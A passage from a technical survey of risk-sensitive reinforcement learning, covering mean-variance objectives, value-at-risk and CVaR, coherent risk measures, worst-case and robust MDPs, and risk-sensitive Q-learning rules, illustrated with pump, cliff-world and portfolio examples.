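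They turn the list into an MDP that has a 1/2 probability of stopping immediately with a total of 0. Otherwise, the agent passes through one state for each number and either gains or loses that number there. For the list 3, 5, 8, it can gain 3 and 5 and lose 8, so the total is 0 in every run. For 3, 5, 9, no combination of gains and losses gives 0. The variance can be zero exactly when the list can be split evenly, so a quick way to find out whether zero variance is possible would also be a quick way to solve the splitting problem.

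Hard instances of the splitting problem need numbers with many digits. If every reward is a whole number no larger than $K$ in size, the total after $T$ steps has at most $2KT + 1$ possible values, which a computer can easily handle unless $K$ is very large. Mannor and Tsitsiklis add the total so far to the state and use linear programming to find the lowest average of $G^2$ for each narrow range of means. Subtracting the square of the mean gives approximately the lowest variance. They offer no such method for policies that depend only on the time and the original state, because that problem remains NP-hard even when every reward is 1, 0 or −1.

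The result therefore rules out a fast exact method that works in all cases, but useful methods may still exist for particular cases. *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes the problem as still lacking an efficient approach when rewards accumulate over a finite horizon.

### A portfolio and the Sharpe ratio

Tamar and colleagues give up on finding the best policy and look for a locally optimal one. They use a policy gradient method, which describes the policy by adjustable parameters and repeatedly changes these a little in the direction that improves the objective. They first derive a version of Sobel's formula for episodes that end when the process returns to a given state. (They remark that Sobel's discounted version has a factor of γ, but the variance requires γ². With γ, the pump's variance would come out as 200 instead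 of 115.)

The gradient of the variance contains the product of the mean and the gradient of the mean, and a single run can't provide an unbiased estimate of that product. The algorithm therefore keeps running estimates of the mean and the variance and updates them faster than the policy. Tamar and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to a local optimum.

Such an optimum can be poor. In their example, an agent twice chooses between +1 and −1, and the variance of its total must not exceed 0.5. Suppose it starts with a policy of choosing +1 and then −1, which always gives a total of 0. Small changes can raise the probability of a second +1 to about 0.15, where the variance reaches the limit and the mean is 0.29. Always choosing +1 would give a total of 2 with no variance, but raising the probability further in small steps would exceed the limit before reaching that policy.

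In the experiment, an investor holds a liquid asset with a fixed interest rate and can move part of the money into a non-liquid one. The non-liquid asset has a changing interest rate, can't be sold before it matures and may default. The algorithm trained three policies: one to maximize the expected total return, one to maximize it while keeping the variance at or below 20, and one to maximize the Sharpe ratio, which is the mean divided by the standard deviation. The policy that maximized only the expected return took more risk and earned more than the one with the variance limit. The Sharpe-ratio policy almost never bought the non-liquid asset.

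Tamar and colleagues call this last result interesting and suggest that other risk measures might be more prudent. Part of the explanation is probably that their ratio doesn't subtract the riskless return, which investors usually subtract. A total of 5 with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a ratio of 50, while a total of 10 with a standard deviation of 5 has a ratio of 2. Holding just the liquid asset gives a positive return with almost no variance, so few investments have a higher ratio.

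In a follow-up, *Policy Evaluation with Variance Related Risk Criteria in Markov Decision Processes*, Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor (2013) extended temporal-difference learning to estimate the variance of a policy's return from experience. This allows Sobel's kind of evaluation without a model, but the agent still faces the same trade-off between a higher return and a less variable one.

### Value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk

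Banks often describe a risk by a single bad-case figure. The value-at-risk at level α is the return that a policy falls short of in at most a fraction α of runs:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(G) = \max\{x : P(G < x) \le \alpha\}$$

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average return over the worst fraction α of runs. It averages the value-at-risk over all levels up to α:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \mathrm{VaR}_\beta(G)\, d\beta$$

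Many authors apply both measures to losses, where lower is better. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz do this and also list "Average Value-at-Risk" and "Expected Shortfall" as other names for CVaR.

At α = 0.05, the sure 50 from the first section has a value-at-risk and a CVaR of 50, while the 5% chance of 1,000 has 0 for both. At α = 0.96, the gamble's value-at-risk is 1,000, but its CVaR is only 10.4, because nearly all of the worst 96% of outcomes are still zero. At α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary average, and the two lotteries tie at 50. If the prize were a million, the gamble would be worth 50,000 on average, but its CVaR at α = 0.05 would still be 0, so a decision maker who used only that CVaR would still choose the sure 50.

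A rare loss shows how value-at-risk and CVaR differ. Suppose a machine pays 100 per run, except that with probability 0.04 it fails and costs 1,000. Its value-at-risk at 0.05 is 100, since the failure is rarer than 5%. The worst 5% of runs consist of the 4% with a failure and 1% without, so the CVaR is (0.04 × (−1,000) + 0.01 × 100) / 0.05 = −780. If the failure cost 2,000, the value-at-risk would still be 100, but the CVaR would fall to −1,580.

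### What a measure of risk should satisfy

Philippe Artzner, Freddy Delbaen, Jean-Marc Eber and David Heath set out four requirements in *Coherent Measures of Risk* (1999), and call a measure coherent if it meets them all. If $\rho(X)$ is the value that the measure assigns to a gamble $X$, in units of return, the requirements are as follows:

- Monotonicity: if $X$ is at least as good as $Y$ in every outcome, then $\rho(X) \ge \rho(Y)$.
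- Translation: adding a sure amount $c$ to $X$ adds $c$ to its value.
- Positive homogeneity: multiplying every outcome by a positive number multiplies the value by the same number.
- Superadditivity: $\rho(X+Y) \ge \rho(X) + \rho(Y)$, so that combining two gambles never makes them worse. (For losses, the inequality points the other way and the name is subadditivity.)

| Criterion | Monotonicity | Translation | Homogeneity | Superadditivity |
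|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean − c × variance | no | yes | no | no |
| Mean − c × standard deviation | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Exponential criterion | yes | yes | no | no |
| Value-at-risk | yes | yes | yes | no |
| CVaR | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Two independent copies of the machine show a flaw in value-at-risk. Each has a value-at-risk of 100 at the 0.05 level. The chance that at least one fails is 7.8%, which is above 5%, so together they have a value-at-risk of −900. A bank that limits value-at-risk would approve each machine on its own but might reject the pair. The CVaR of the pair is about −935, which is better than −1560, the sum of the two machines' individual CVaRs of −780.

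Homogeneity is the most doubtful of the four requirements. If a company can survive a loss of 1,000 but not one of 10,000, it may reasonably treat the second as more than ten times as bad. The exponential criterion fails homogeneity because its users become more cautious as the stakes grow. Doubling a gamble more than doubles the deduction for risk, which is also why the criterion isn't superadditive. Someone who weighs losses this way has no reason to regard coherence as decisive.

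CVaR is also the lowest expected return that an adversary can cause by changing the probabilities of outcomes. In the form given in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025), the adversary may multiply each probability by up to 1/α, as long as the probabilities still add up to 1. For the machine, the adversary raises the probability of failure from 0.04 to 0.8, and the expected return becomes 0.8 × (−1,000) + 0.2 × 100 = −780, as before. As α approaches zero, the limit on the multiplier disappears and CVaR approaches the worst possible return.

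### Optimizing CVaR with a target

R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev found a formula in 2000 that turns CVaR into a maximization over a single number η:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \max_\eta \Big\{ \eta - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\eta - G,\, 0)\big] \Big\}$$

We can think of η as a target and the expectation as the average shortfall below it. Raising the target by 1 adds 1 to the first term and increases the average shortfall by the probability of missing the target. Since the formula divides the shortfall by α, the two effects balance when that probability is α, so the best target is the value-at-risk. For the machine, the target is 100 and the average shortfall is 0.04 × 1,100 = 44, which again gives 100 − 44/0.05 = −780.

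For a fixed target, the agent only has to minimize the expected amount by which the return falls short of it. Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott showed in 2011 that this problem is an ordinary MDP if the state also records how much of the target remains. After a reward $r$, a remaining target $y$ becomes $(y - r)/\gamma$. The agent solves this larger MDP and then searches for the best initial target.

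A two-step example shows why the agent needs the extra information. The first step gives a reward of 0 or 10 with equal probability. In the second step, the agent chooses between a certain reward of 4 and another gamble with equal chances of 0 and 10. Rewards are not discounted, and α is 3/4.

| After 0 | After 10 | Possible totals | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure 4 | Sure 4 | 4, 14 | 7.33 |
| Gamble | Gamble | 0, 10, 20 | 6.67 |
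| Sure 4 | Gamble | 4, 10, 20 | 6.00 |
| Gamble | Sure 4 | 0, 10, 14 | 8.00 |

The best policy gambles after a first payment of 0 and takes the sure 4 after a first payment of 10. Its target is 14. After a payment of 0, the agent will fall short of the target whatever it does, so it takes the gamble, which has the higher average. After a payment of 10, it needs only 4 more, which the sure option guarantees. No policy that ignores the first payment can do better than 7.33, even if it randomizes.

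*Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) addresses a practical flaw in Bäuerle and Ott's method. The larger MDP gives no reward until the end, when the agent receives minus its shortfall, so in a process that never ends, value iteration started from zero stays at zero. Muni and colleagues instead give the agent a new reward at each step, equal to the amount by which the original reward reduces the remaining shortfall. In the example, after a first reward of 10, the sure 4 earns 4, while the gamble earns only 2 on average because a win of 10 counts only up to the remaining 4. With these new rewards, value iteration converges from any bounded starting guess.

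They tested the method on a grid in which a robot is penalized 1 for each step and 10 for entering a crater, and sometimes slips in an unintended direction. They divided the possible targets into 5,000 levels and ran each algorithm with ten random seeds. The values cover all the targets, so a single run yields policies for every α. At small α, the policies had a better CVaR than the risk-neutral policy. At α between about 0.5 and 0.6, the robot switched from a short corridor to a longer route with less risk of craters.

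The guarantee is weaker in the far tail because the error bound is proportional to 1/α. With γ = 0.9 and targets spaced 0.01 apart, the bound is 0.09 at α = 1 and 9 at α = 0.01. The experiments used only problems small enough to store the values in a table.

Some earlier methods tried to avoid the target by splitting CVaR into CVaRs at the next states, using the distorted probabilities. Muni and colleagues report that Hau and colleagues (2023) and Godbout and Durand (2025) showed that this approach can fail to find the best policy.

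### Learning the whole distribution

An agent that knows the full distribution of the return can calculate any of these measures. In 2010, Tetsuro Morimura and colleagues used the Bellman-like equation for distributions, which Chung and Sobel had studied in 1987, to estimate the density of the return from experience. García and Fernández's survey lists this work, along with value-at-risk, under "other optimization criteria".

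The approach became widespread as distributional reinforcement learning. One common version, which Will Dabney and colleagues published in 2018, stores a set of quantiles of the return for each state and action. To learn the 10% quantile, the agent raises its estimate by 0.1 of a step whenever a sampled return is above it and lowers it by 0.9 of a step whenever one is below. The estimate settles where one sample in ten falls below it.

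Most distributional agents still choose the action with the highest average return. To make one risk-averse, a designer can have it choose the action whose remaining return has the highest CVaR. Muni and colleagues cite a proof by Shiau Hong Lim and Ilyas Malik (2022) that this rule optimizes neither the CVaR of the total nor a CVaR applied step by step. In the two-step example, the second gamble has a CVaR of 3.33 on its own, so the agent always takes the sure 4, and the CVaR of its total is 7.33 instead of 8. To do better, the agent also needs to know how much it has already earned. Bernardo Ávila Pires and colleagues (2025) therefore combine distributional methods with an enlarged state.

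### Training on the worst runs

Large problems often call for a policy gradient method. Aviv Tamar and colleagues published one for CVaR in 2015. The agent carries out $N$ runs, finds the cutoff $\hat q$ below which the worst fraction α of returns lie, and changes the policy parameters in the direction

$$\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i:\,G_i \le \hat q} (G_i - \hat q) \sum_t \nabla \log \pi(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})$$

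Here $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. Each run in the tail makes its actions less likely, and runs further below the cutoff have a stronger effect. Other runs have no effect.

Luo and Delage (2026) object in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* that an agent optimizing CVaR learns only from its worst runs. With 20 runs per update and α = 0.1, it learns from two and discards 18. Since it discards the good runs, it can't learn from its successes, a problem that Ido Greenberg and colleagues named "blindness to success" in 2022. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) puts the effective sample size at α times the number of runs, so at α = 0.1 an agent needs ten times as many runs to learn from the same number as an agent that uses them all.

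Learning can also stop completely. In a maze with a penalty of 1 per step and a limit of 100 steps, an untrained agent may fail to reach the exit in most runs. All the runs in the tail then have the same return, which equals the cutoff $\hat q$. Every $G_i - \hat q$ in the tail is therefore zero, and the policy doesn't change even if a few of the other runs found the exit.

Luo and Delage review several proposed remedies. Greenberg and colleagues sample dangerous conditions more often, but this requires control over the randomness in the environment. Luo and colleagues (2024) mix a risk-neutral policy with an adjustable one, which helps mainly when the two kinds of policy agree in most states. Ju-Hyun Kim and Seungki Min (2024) train a predictor of whether a run will end in the tail and use its predictions to weight the run's rewards.

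Harry Mead and colleagues (2025) cap each return at the best target and reward the agent at each step for its progress towards the cap. A run that reaches the cap then counts as better than one that doesn't, so successful runs contribute to learning. These rewards are similar to the step rewards of Muni and colleagues, whose Q-learning algorithm also saves data by using each observed step to update the values for all 5,000 targets. It can do this because the reward determines how any remaining target changes. These methods suggest that the wasted data results largely from the way the 2015 method estimates the gradient, rather than from CVaR itself. To set the cap, however, the agent must know or estimate the value-at-risk of the best policy before it has found that policy.

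Luo and Delage add a second term to the gradient that improves the quantiles in the tail. Quantiles satisfy a Bellman-like equation, so this term can learn from every run. They compared their method with the 2015 method and several of the remedies in three environments, with ten seeds each:

- In a maze at α = 0.1, the shortest path crosses a square whose reward has a standard deviation of 30. The 2015 method failed to learn a reasonable policy, and the predictor method improved at first and then failed. Return capping earned high returns but didn't settle on the safe path with every seed. Luo and Delage's method did.
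- In a lunar landing simulation at α = 0.2, landing on the right adds a random reward with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 100. Only their method learned to land on the left almost every time.
- In a task of balancing a pole at α = 0.2, each step in one region adds noise with a standard deviation of 10. The 2015 method learned to avoid the region but took longer than the others. Return capping and the predictor method earned high returns without consistently avoiding it, and Luo and Delage's method did both.

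They leave open whether their quantile updates converge from an arbitrary starting point. An agent also gives up little by being cautious in these environments. In the landing and balancing tasks, the noise averages zero, so an agent can avoid it without giving up any expected reward from the noise itself. Only the maze has a clear trade-off, because the safer path is longer. The results therefore show that an agent can learn to avoid pointless risk from 20 runs per update, but provide little evidence about how well it would weigh a rare disaster against a substantial gain.

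## Risk as the worst case

As α approaches zero, CVaR approaches the worst possible return. Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, makes this worst return the objective. Most researchers in reinforcement learning took it for granted that an agent should optimize an average, and Heger objects that the average can be "treacherous" as a basis for decisions. Under his alternative, the minimax criterion, the agent looks for the policy that achieves

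$$\max_\pi \min_{\omega \in \Omega_\pi} G(\omega)$$

where $\Omega_\pi$ contains every run ω that can occur under policy π. The probability of a run makes no difference as long as the run is possible. (The name comes from problems with costs, where the agent minimizes the maximum.)

García and Fernández reproduce an example of Heger's with three states and two policies. Policy π has an expected return of 311 + 2γ and a worst return of 44 + 2γ. Policy μ has an expected return and a worst return of 310 + 2γ. A risk-neutral agent chooses π, while an agent using Heger's worst-case criterion chooses μ, which lowers the expected return by 1 and raises the worst return by 266.

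The example makes the criterion look better than it is because the safer policy sacrifices little average return. If μ always returned 45 + 2γ, Heger's agent would still choose it, giving up 266 on average to raise the worst return by 1.

The worst-case criterion can give up a large average return to avoid a very unlikely loss. Suppose hard running has only a one-in-a-million chance of breaking the pump at each step, and gentle running gives no reward. Hard running then has an average return of almost 50, but its worst return is still −3.3, which occurs if the pump breaks at every opportunity. Gentle running never returns less than 0, so Heger's agent always runs the pump gently.

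### A rule that only lowers its estimates

Heger's learning rule, $\hat Q$-learning, changes Watkins's Q-learning in one respect. After each step, the agent keeps the lower of its old estimate and the new evidence:

$$\hat Q(s,a) \leftarrow \min\Big\{\hat Q(s,a),\; r + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat Q(s',a')\Big\}$$

The rule needs no step size because it doesn't average anything. It can't raise an estimate, so the designer has to start every estimate at least as high as the true worst-case value.

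With the pump's original rewards, 50 is a safe initial estimate, since no run can return more. A hard step that the pump survives gives 10 + 0.8 × 50 = 50, so the estimate stays the same. The first repair lowers the estimate for a broken pump to −14 + 0.8 × 50 = 26, and the next breakdown lowers the estimate for hard running to 10 + 0.8 × 26 = 30.8. With enough experience of both actions, the estimates settle at 14.8 for hard running and 25 for gentle running. No number of successful hard steps can raise the 14.8. A faulty sensor reading that reported a breakdown would have the same permanent effect as a real one.

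*Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies a related method that takes the minimum over all next states observed so far. It proves that the estimates never fall below the true worst-case values and never rise as data accumulate. The agent therefore remains pessimistic about any disaster it has seen, but its estimates don't account for disasters it hasn't seen. If an action leads to disaster once in a thousand tries, the agent will probably take it hundreds of times before its estimate reflects the danger.

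### Gaskett's cliff

Chris Gaskett tested Heger's rule in 2003 on a version of the cliff world in which the agent's moves sometimes go wrong. *Risk-Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Law, 2005) reports that the agent learned to jump off the cliff from the starting square when it always took the action with the highest estimate, and learned a risky path close to the edge when it sometimes explored at random.

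Jumping makes sense under the minimax criterion if a fall is possible on every route. Suppose each step carries a penalty of 1, a fall carries a penalty of 100 and ends the run, and there is no discounting. An agent that slips after three more steps gets a total penalty 3 higher than one that jumps immediately. Jumping therefore has the better worst case, and the criterion ignores the good chance of reaching the goal. Gaskett concluded that the criterion suits games against an adversary but not other problems.

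His alternative, β-pessimistic Q-learning, blends the best and worst next actions:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\Big[r + \gamma\big((1-\beta)\max_{a'} Q(s',a') + \beta \min_{a'} Q(s',a')\big) - Q(s,a)\Big]$$

Here α is again the step size, and β, between 0 and 1, sets the degree of pessimism. (García and Fernández omit the final $-Q(s,a)$ from the formula, without which the estimate would not settle.) Law reports that at β = 0.5 the agent was about as pessimistic as Heger's, although it sometimes reached the goal.

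Gaskett's rule with β = 1 differs from Heger's minimax rule, although García and Fernández write that β = 1 gives the minimax algorithm. Heger's rule uses the worst next state, while Gaskett's uses the worst next action and still averages over next states. Gaskett's rule would suit a setting that *SQT* (2024) describes, in which a malicious adversary may take over control in the next state. For the pump, β = 1 gives 26.2 for hard running and 25 for gentle running. Even the most pessimistic version of Gaskett's rule therefore favors hard running, because its pessimism is about the operator's next action and has little to do with breakdowns.

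Heger also proposed a milder criterion in 1994, which excludes a policy's lowest returns if their total probability is below a set level. This is essentially value-at-risk, so it doesn't account for the size of a loss that is rare enough.

### The worst model instead of the worst outcome

An agent can also judge each policy by its expected return under the worst of a set of possible models. *Robust Q-learning Algorithm for Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Uncertainty* (2022) gives the usual reason, which is that real environments are too complex for anyone to capture their probabilities fully, so algorithms train on inaccurate ones.

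Garud Iyengar, in *Robust Dynamic Programming*, and Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, worked out the theory of these robust MDPs. Both papers appeared in 2005. The designer specifies an uncertainty set $\mathcal P$ of possible transition models, and the agent looks for

$$\max_\pi \min_{P \in \mathcal P} \mathbb E_{\pi,P}[G]$$

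If each state and action has its own set $\mathcal P_{s,a}$ of possible probabilities, the Bellman equation needs just one more minimization:

$$V(s) = \max_a \Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{p \in \mathcal P_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,V(s') \Big\}$$

The pump problem is easy to solve because the operator has a choice in only one state, when the pump is working. Suppose the operator knows only that hard running breaks the pump with a probability between 0.15 and 0.30. A broken pump is always worth less than a working one, so the worst model is the one with a probability of 0.30. There, hard running is worth 26.8 and gentle running 25, so the operator runs the pump hard. If the upper limit is 0.50 instead, hard running is worth 15.7 in the worst model, and the operator runs the pump gently. The operator's choice changes at an upper limit of about 0.33.

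Heger's agent would choose to run the pump gently in all these cases. The robust operator's choice depends on how much is known about the pump. If it broke in 25 of 100 hard steps, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from 0.165 to 0.335, which is just wide enough to rule out running it hard. With 100 breakdowns in 400 steps, the interval narrows to 0.21 to 0.29, and the operator can run it hard.

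The same idea changes the cliff world. *Bring Your Own (Non-Robust) Algorithm to Solve Robust MDPs* (2023) looks for the transition probabilities that push the agent towards the cliff as strongly as possible, subject to a limit on their divergence from the assumed ones. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_i q_i \ln \frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

The divergence between the two distributions is zero when they are the same and grows as they differ more. If the assumed chance of a slip is 0.1 and the limit on the divergence is 0.05, the worst model allowed has a slip chance of about 0.21. The agent has to allow for about twice as many slips, but it doesn't have to treat a fall as certain, so it has no reason to jump.

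### Why the uncertainty must be independent across states

The robust Bellman equation chooses the worst probabilities separately in each state. This gives the right answer only if the uncertainty set contains every combination of those choices.

Suppose a trader sells umbrellas at one stop and ice cream at the next. The umbrellas earn 10 if it rains, and the ice cream earns 10 if it doesn't. The chance of rain $q$ could be anything from 0 to 1, but it is the same at both stops. The expected total is $10q + 10(1-q) = 10$ for every $q$. The robust Bellman equation instead uses the worst $q$ for each stop, which is 0 for umbrellas and 1 for ice cream, and gives a total of 0. A trader who relied on it would accept a sure 1 instead of making the trip.

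A set that allows every combination is called rectangular. The stricter form, sa-rectangularity, lets the probabilities vary independently for each state-action pair. The weaker form, s-rectangularity, requires independence only between states, so the probabilities for different actions in the same state can be linked. Choosing an action at random may then be best. If the trader must stock either umbrellas or ice cream for a single stop, each choice has a worst-case expected income of 0, while tossing a coin to decide gives an expected income of 5 whatever the chance of rain.

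*Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that no other kind of set works with dynamic programming in general, and calls the search for one "hopeless". *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) also proves that if the robust Bellman equation is correct for every choice of rewards, starting state and discount factor, the set must be s-rectangular after all mixtures of its models are added. A designer with linked uncertainties therefore has to accept too much caution or give up dynamic programming as a general method. Some problems, such as the trader's, are still easy.

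### From exponential aversion to the worst case

Howard and Matheson's exponential criterion treats the probabilities as known, but it is closely related to both kinds of worst case. In *Risk-Sensitive, Minimax, and Mixed Risk-Neutral/Minimax Control of Markov Decision Processes* (1999), Stefano Coraluppi and Steven Marcus show that, over a fixed number of steps, the exponential criterion approaches Heger's criterion as θ grows without limit.

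To see why, let $g$ be the worst return and $p$ its probability. Taking the factor $e^{-\theta g}$ out of the expectation gives

$$CE(G) = g - \frac{1}{\theta}\ln\Big(p + \sum_{i:\,g_i > g} p_i\, e^{-\theta(g_i - g)}\Big)$$

The quantity in brackets lies between $p$ and 1, so the certain equivalent is at most $\frac{1}{\theta}\ln\frac{1}{p}$ above the worst return. As θ grows, this gap shrinks to zero for any $p$ above zero. For the machine that pays 100 but costs 1,000 with probability 0.04, the certain equivalents are as follows:

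| θ | Certain equivalent |
|---|---|
| 0 (risk-neutral) | 56 |
| 0.001 | 23 |
| 0.01 | −678 |
| 0.05 | −936 |
| No limit | −1,000 |

When θ is large, the probability of failure has very little effect on the certain equivalent because of the logarithm. If the machine failed only once in a million runs, its certain equivalent at θ = 0.05 would still be about −724.

For finite θ, the criterion is a worst case over models in which departures from the assumed model carry a price:

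$$CE(G) = \min_Q \Big\{ \mathbb E_Q[G] + \frac{1}{\theta} D(Q\,\|\,P) \Big\}$$

Here $P$ is the assumed distribution over runs, and $Q$ is any alternative that assigns zero probability wherever $P$ does. One can picture an opponent who changes the probabilities to hurt the agent, but each unit of divergence reduces the agent's loss by $1/\theta$.

The proof is short. Let $Z$ be the expected value of $e^{-\theta G}$ under $P$, and let $Q^*$ be the distribution that multiplies each probability $p_i$ by $e^{-\theta g_i}/Z$. Substituting this into the definition of the divergence gives

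$$D(Q\,\|\,Q^*) = D(Q\,\|\,P) + \theta\,\mathbb E_Q[G] + \ln Z$$

A divergence is never negative, so the right-hand side is at least zero. Dividing by θ and rearranging shows that the opponent can't push the total below $-\frac{1}{\theta}\ln Z$, which is the certain equivalent. The opponent reaches this bound by choosing $Q^*$.

For the machine at θ = 0.001, the opponent raises the chance of failure from 4% to 11%. This lowers the expected return from 56 to −22, and the penalty for the change adds 45, which gives the 23 in the table. As θ approaches zero, the penalty becomes so large that the opponent leaves the model unchanged. As θ grows, the penalty almost disappears and the opponent can make the worst outcome nearly certain.

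The same thing happens at each step of Howard and Matheson's recursion. With three steps left, the operator with θ = 0.05 gave a hard run a value of 8.3, well below its average of 10.25. In the opponent's version, the chance of a breakdown rises from 0.25 to 0.46, which lowers the average to 6.2. Adding the opponent's penalty of 2.1 gives 8.3 again. Jacobson's control problem also fits this pattern. Shifting the mean of normal noise with variance 1 by $w$ creates a divergence of $w^2/2$. At θ = 1/4 each unit of divergence carries a penalty of 4, so his opponent's total penalty is $2w^2$.

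García and Fernández credit Takayuki Osogami (2012) and Teodor Moldovan and Pieter Abbeel (2012) with showing that an MDP with exponential utility is equivalent to a robust MDP. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz give a more general formula that covers other divergences and CVaR. With CVaR, the opponent incurs no penalty but faces a limit on each change. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz cite 1996 work by Paolo Dai Pra and colleagues for the connection to robust decisions.

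Because of this equivalence, an observer can't always tell from an operator's choices whether the operator dislikes chance or distrusts the model. But data should affect the two attitudes differently. Ten years of watching the pump give the operator good reason to shrink the uncertainty set, but no reason to lower θ.

### The charge of excessive caution

In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2002), Oliver Mihatsch and Ralph Neuneier call the worst-case criterion "typically too restrictive". García and Fernández also consider it too restrictive, because it takes account of severe events so rare that they may never occur.

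The criticism is fair when the worst case is taken over every possible outcome, however unlikely. Heger's criterion is suitable when the agent faces a real adversary, or when a disaster is so bad that no gain could justify any chance of it. But if the same disaster is possible under every policy, the criterion can't rank policies by how likely they make it, which is why Gaskett's agent jumped off the cliff.

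Coraluppi and Marcus propose using the worst case as a constraint instead of a goal. Their mixed criterion, which they state for costs, maximizes the expected return among policies whose worst return stays at or above a floor. For the pump with its original rewards, a floor of 14.8 allows the operator to start with hard running. If the pump breaks on the first step, only gentle running from then on can keep the return at or above the floor. If it survives, the money earned gives the operator a reserve that allows more risk later.

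The best policy of this kind averages about 29.2. That is less than 1 below the average from running the pump hard all the time, and the worst return rises from −3.3 to 14.8. Coraluppi and Marcus acknowledge that the policy is more complex, because the operator has to keep track of past earnings. They also find that adjusting θ in the exponential criterion is not generally an effective way to trade off the average and the worst case.

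In a robust MDP, the agent's caution depends mostly on the uncertainty set. A common choice is the set of all distributions within a certain Wasserstein distance of a reference model. This distance measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. *Q-Learning under Finite Model Uncertainty* (2024) criticizes this choice because the set contains many distributions that nobody meant to include.

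For example, an investor may expect a share price to either jump or crash, and buy a position that pays in both cases. A neighbourhood wide enough to include both models also includes one in which the price stays the same and the position pays nothing. *Q-Learning under Finite Model Uncertainty* instead lets the designer list a few specific models for each state and action. In its experiments, this could outperform both the non-robust and the Wasserstein methods when the real uncertainty was between a small number of models. A designer who leaves the true model off the list loses the guarantee.

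Some dangers are neither on a list nor near a reference model. *Learning to Be Cautious* (2025) notes that work on safe reinforcement learning often specifies safe behaviour through constraints that the agent must not violate. The paper instead studies whether a trained agent acts cautiously the first time it meets an unfamiliar situation. A confidence interval for the pump's breakdown rate does not help answer this question if the unfamiliar situation is, for example, a leak.

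Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, also start from the problem that nobody can list in advance all the bad outcomes in a complex environment. Their idealized agent considers a set of models of the whole world and maximizes its expected reward under the worst of them. A single parameter controls how many models the set includes, and so how pessimistic the agent is.

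Pessimism can also keep an agent from learning that its caution is unnecessary. The operator who saw 25 breakdowns in 100 steps chose gentle running because the upper end of the interval was 0.335. Gentle running doesn't show how often hard running breaks the pump, so the interval never shrinks and the operator keeps running the pump gently, even if the true rate is 0.25 and hard running would earn 5 more on average. Cohen and Hutter's agent can defer to a mentor, whose actions may provide the observations that the agent is too pessimistic to collect itself.

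## Risk as worse-than-expected outcomes during learning

Heger's agent can learn from one step at a time because finding a minimum requires no averaging. Howard and Matheson's exponential criterion requires an average, but Q-learning's usual way of averaging gives the wrong value.

Q-learning's estimate converges to the mean of its observations, but for the exponential criterion no single observation has the criterion's value as its mean. The certain equivalent of one observed outcome $x$ is $-\frac{1}{\theta}\ln e^{-\theta x} = x$, so a learner that converts each outcome to its certain equivalent and then averages gets the ordinary average.

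The lottery ticket that pays 1,000 with probability 0.05 has a certain equivalent of 32.1 at θ = 0.001. Converting each outcome separately and then averaging gives 50 instead. Averaging the certain equivalents of pairs of sampled outcomes gives 38.6. Larger batches come closer to 32.1, but Q-learning updates its estimate after every transition.

Delétang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021) say in *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* that, for this reason, no rule can estimate the criterion from single samples of an arbitrary unknown distribution. Ralph Neuneier and Oliver Mihatsch had already called such an algorithm impossible in 1998, but both claims are too strong.

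### Learning the exponential directly

One solution is to learn the expected exponential and take the logarithm only at the end. In Howard and Matheson's equation for $e^{-\theta v}$, the expectation has no logarithm around it, so single samples have the right mean. A learning rule of this kind is

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\frac{e^{-\theta r}\min_{a'} Q(s',a')}{Q(s_0,a_0)} - Q(s,a)\right]$$

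Here $Q$ measures disutility, so the best action has the lowest value. The pair $(s_0,a_0)$ is a fixed reference. The division stops the entries from repeatedly growing or shrinking by the factor λ from Howard and Matheson's long-run analysis. The reference entry then settles at λ, from which the gain can be calculated. For the undiscounted pump at θ = 0.05, with gentle running as the reference, the entry settles at 0.779 and the gain is 5, as before.

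Vivek Borkar's *Q-learning for risk-sensitive control* (2002) proves that, for finite Markov chains, its risk-sensitive version of Q-learning converges to the desired solution with probability one. A year earlier, Borkar published a related actor–critic method, which adjusts a policy while using a second set of estimates to evaluate it.

A table with one entry per state and action is too large for many problems. In 2008, Basu and colleagues replaced it with linear function approximation, which describes each state by a few features and learns one weight per feature. *A Learning Algorithm for Risk-Sensitive Cost* proves that this version converges. It also extends the method to continuous states.

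The exponentials can still make learning erratic. At θ = 1, the reward of −14 for a single repair multiplies the target by 1.2 million, so one observation can outweigh everything the agent has learned so far.

### Giving bad surprises more weight

Neuneier and Mihatsch, who worked at Siemens, changed the definition of risk instead. They published the idea in a 1998 conference paper, *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, and developed it in their 2002 article of the same name. Their learner computes the usual temporal-difference error δ and then scales it according to its sign:

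$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \begin{cases} (1-\kappa)\,\delta & \text{if } \delta \ge 0 \\ (1+\kappa)\,\delta & \text{if } \delta < 0 \end{cases}$$

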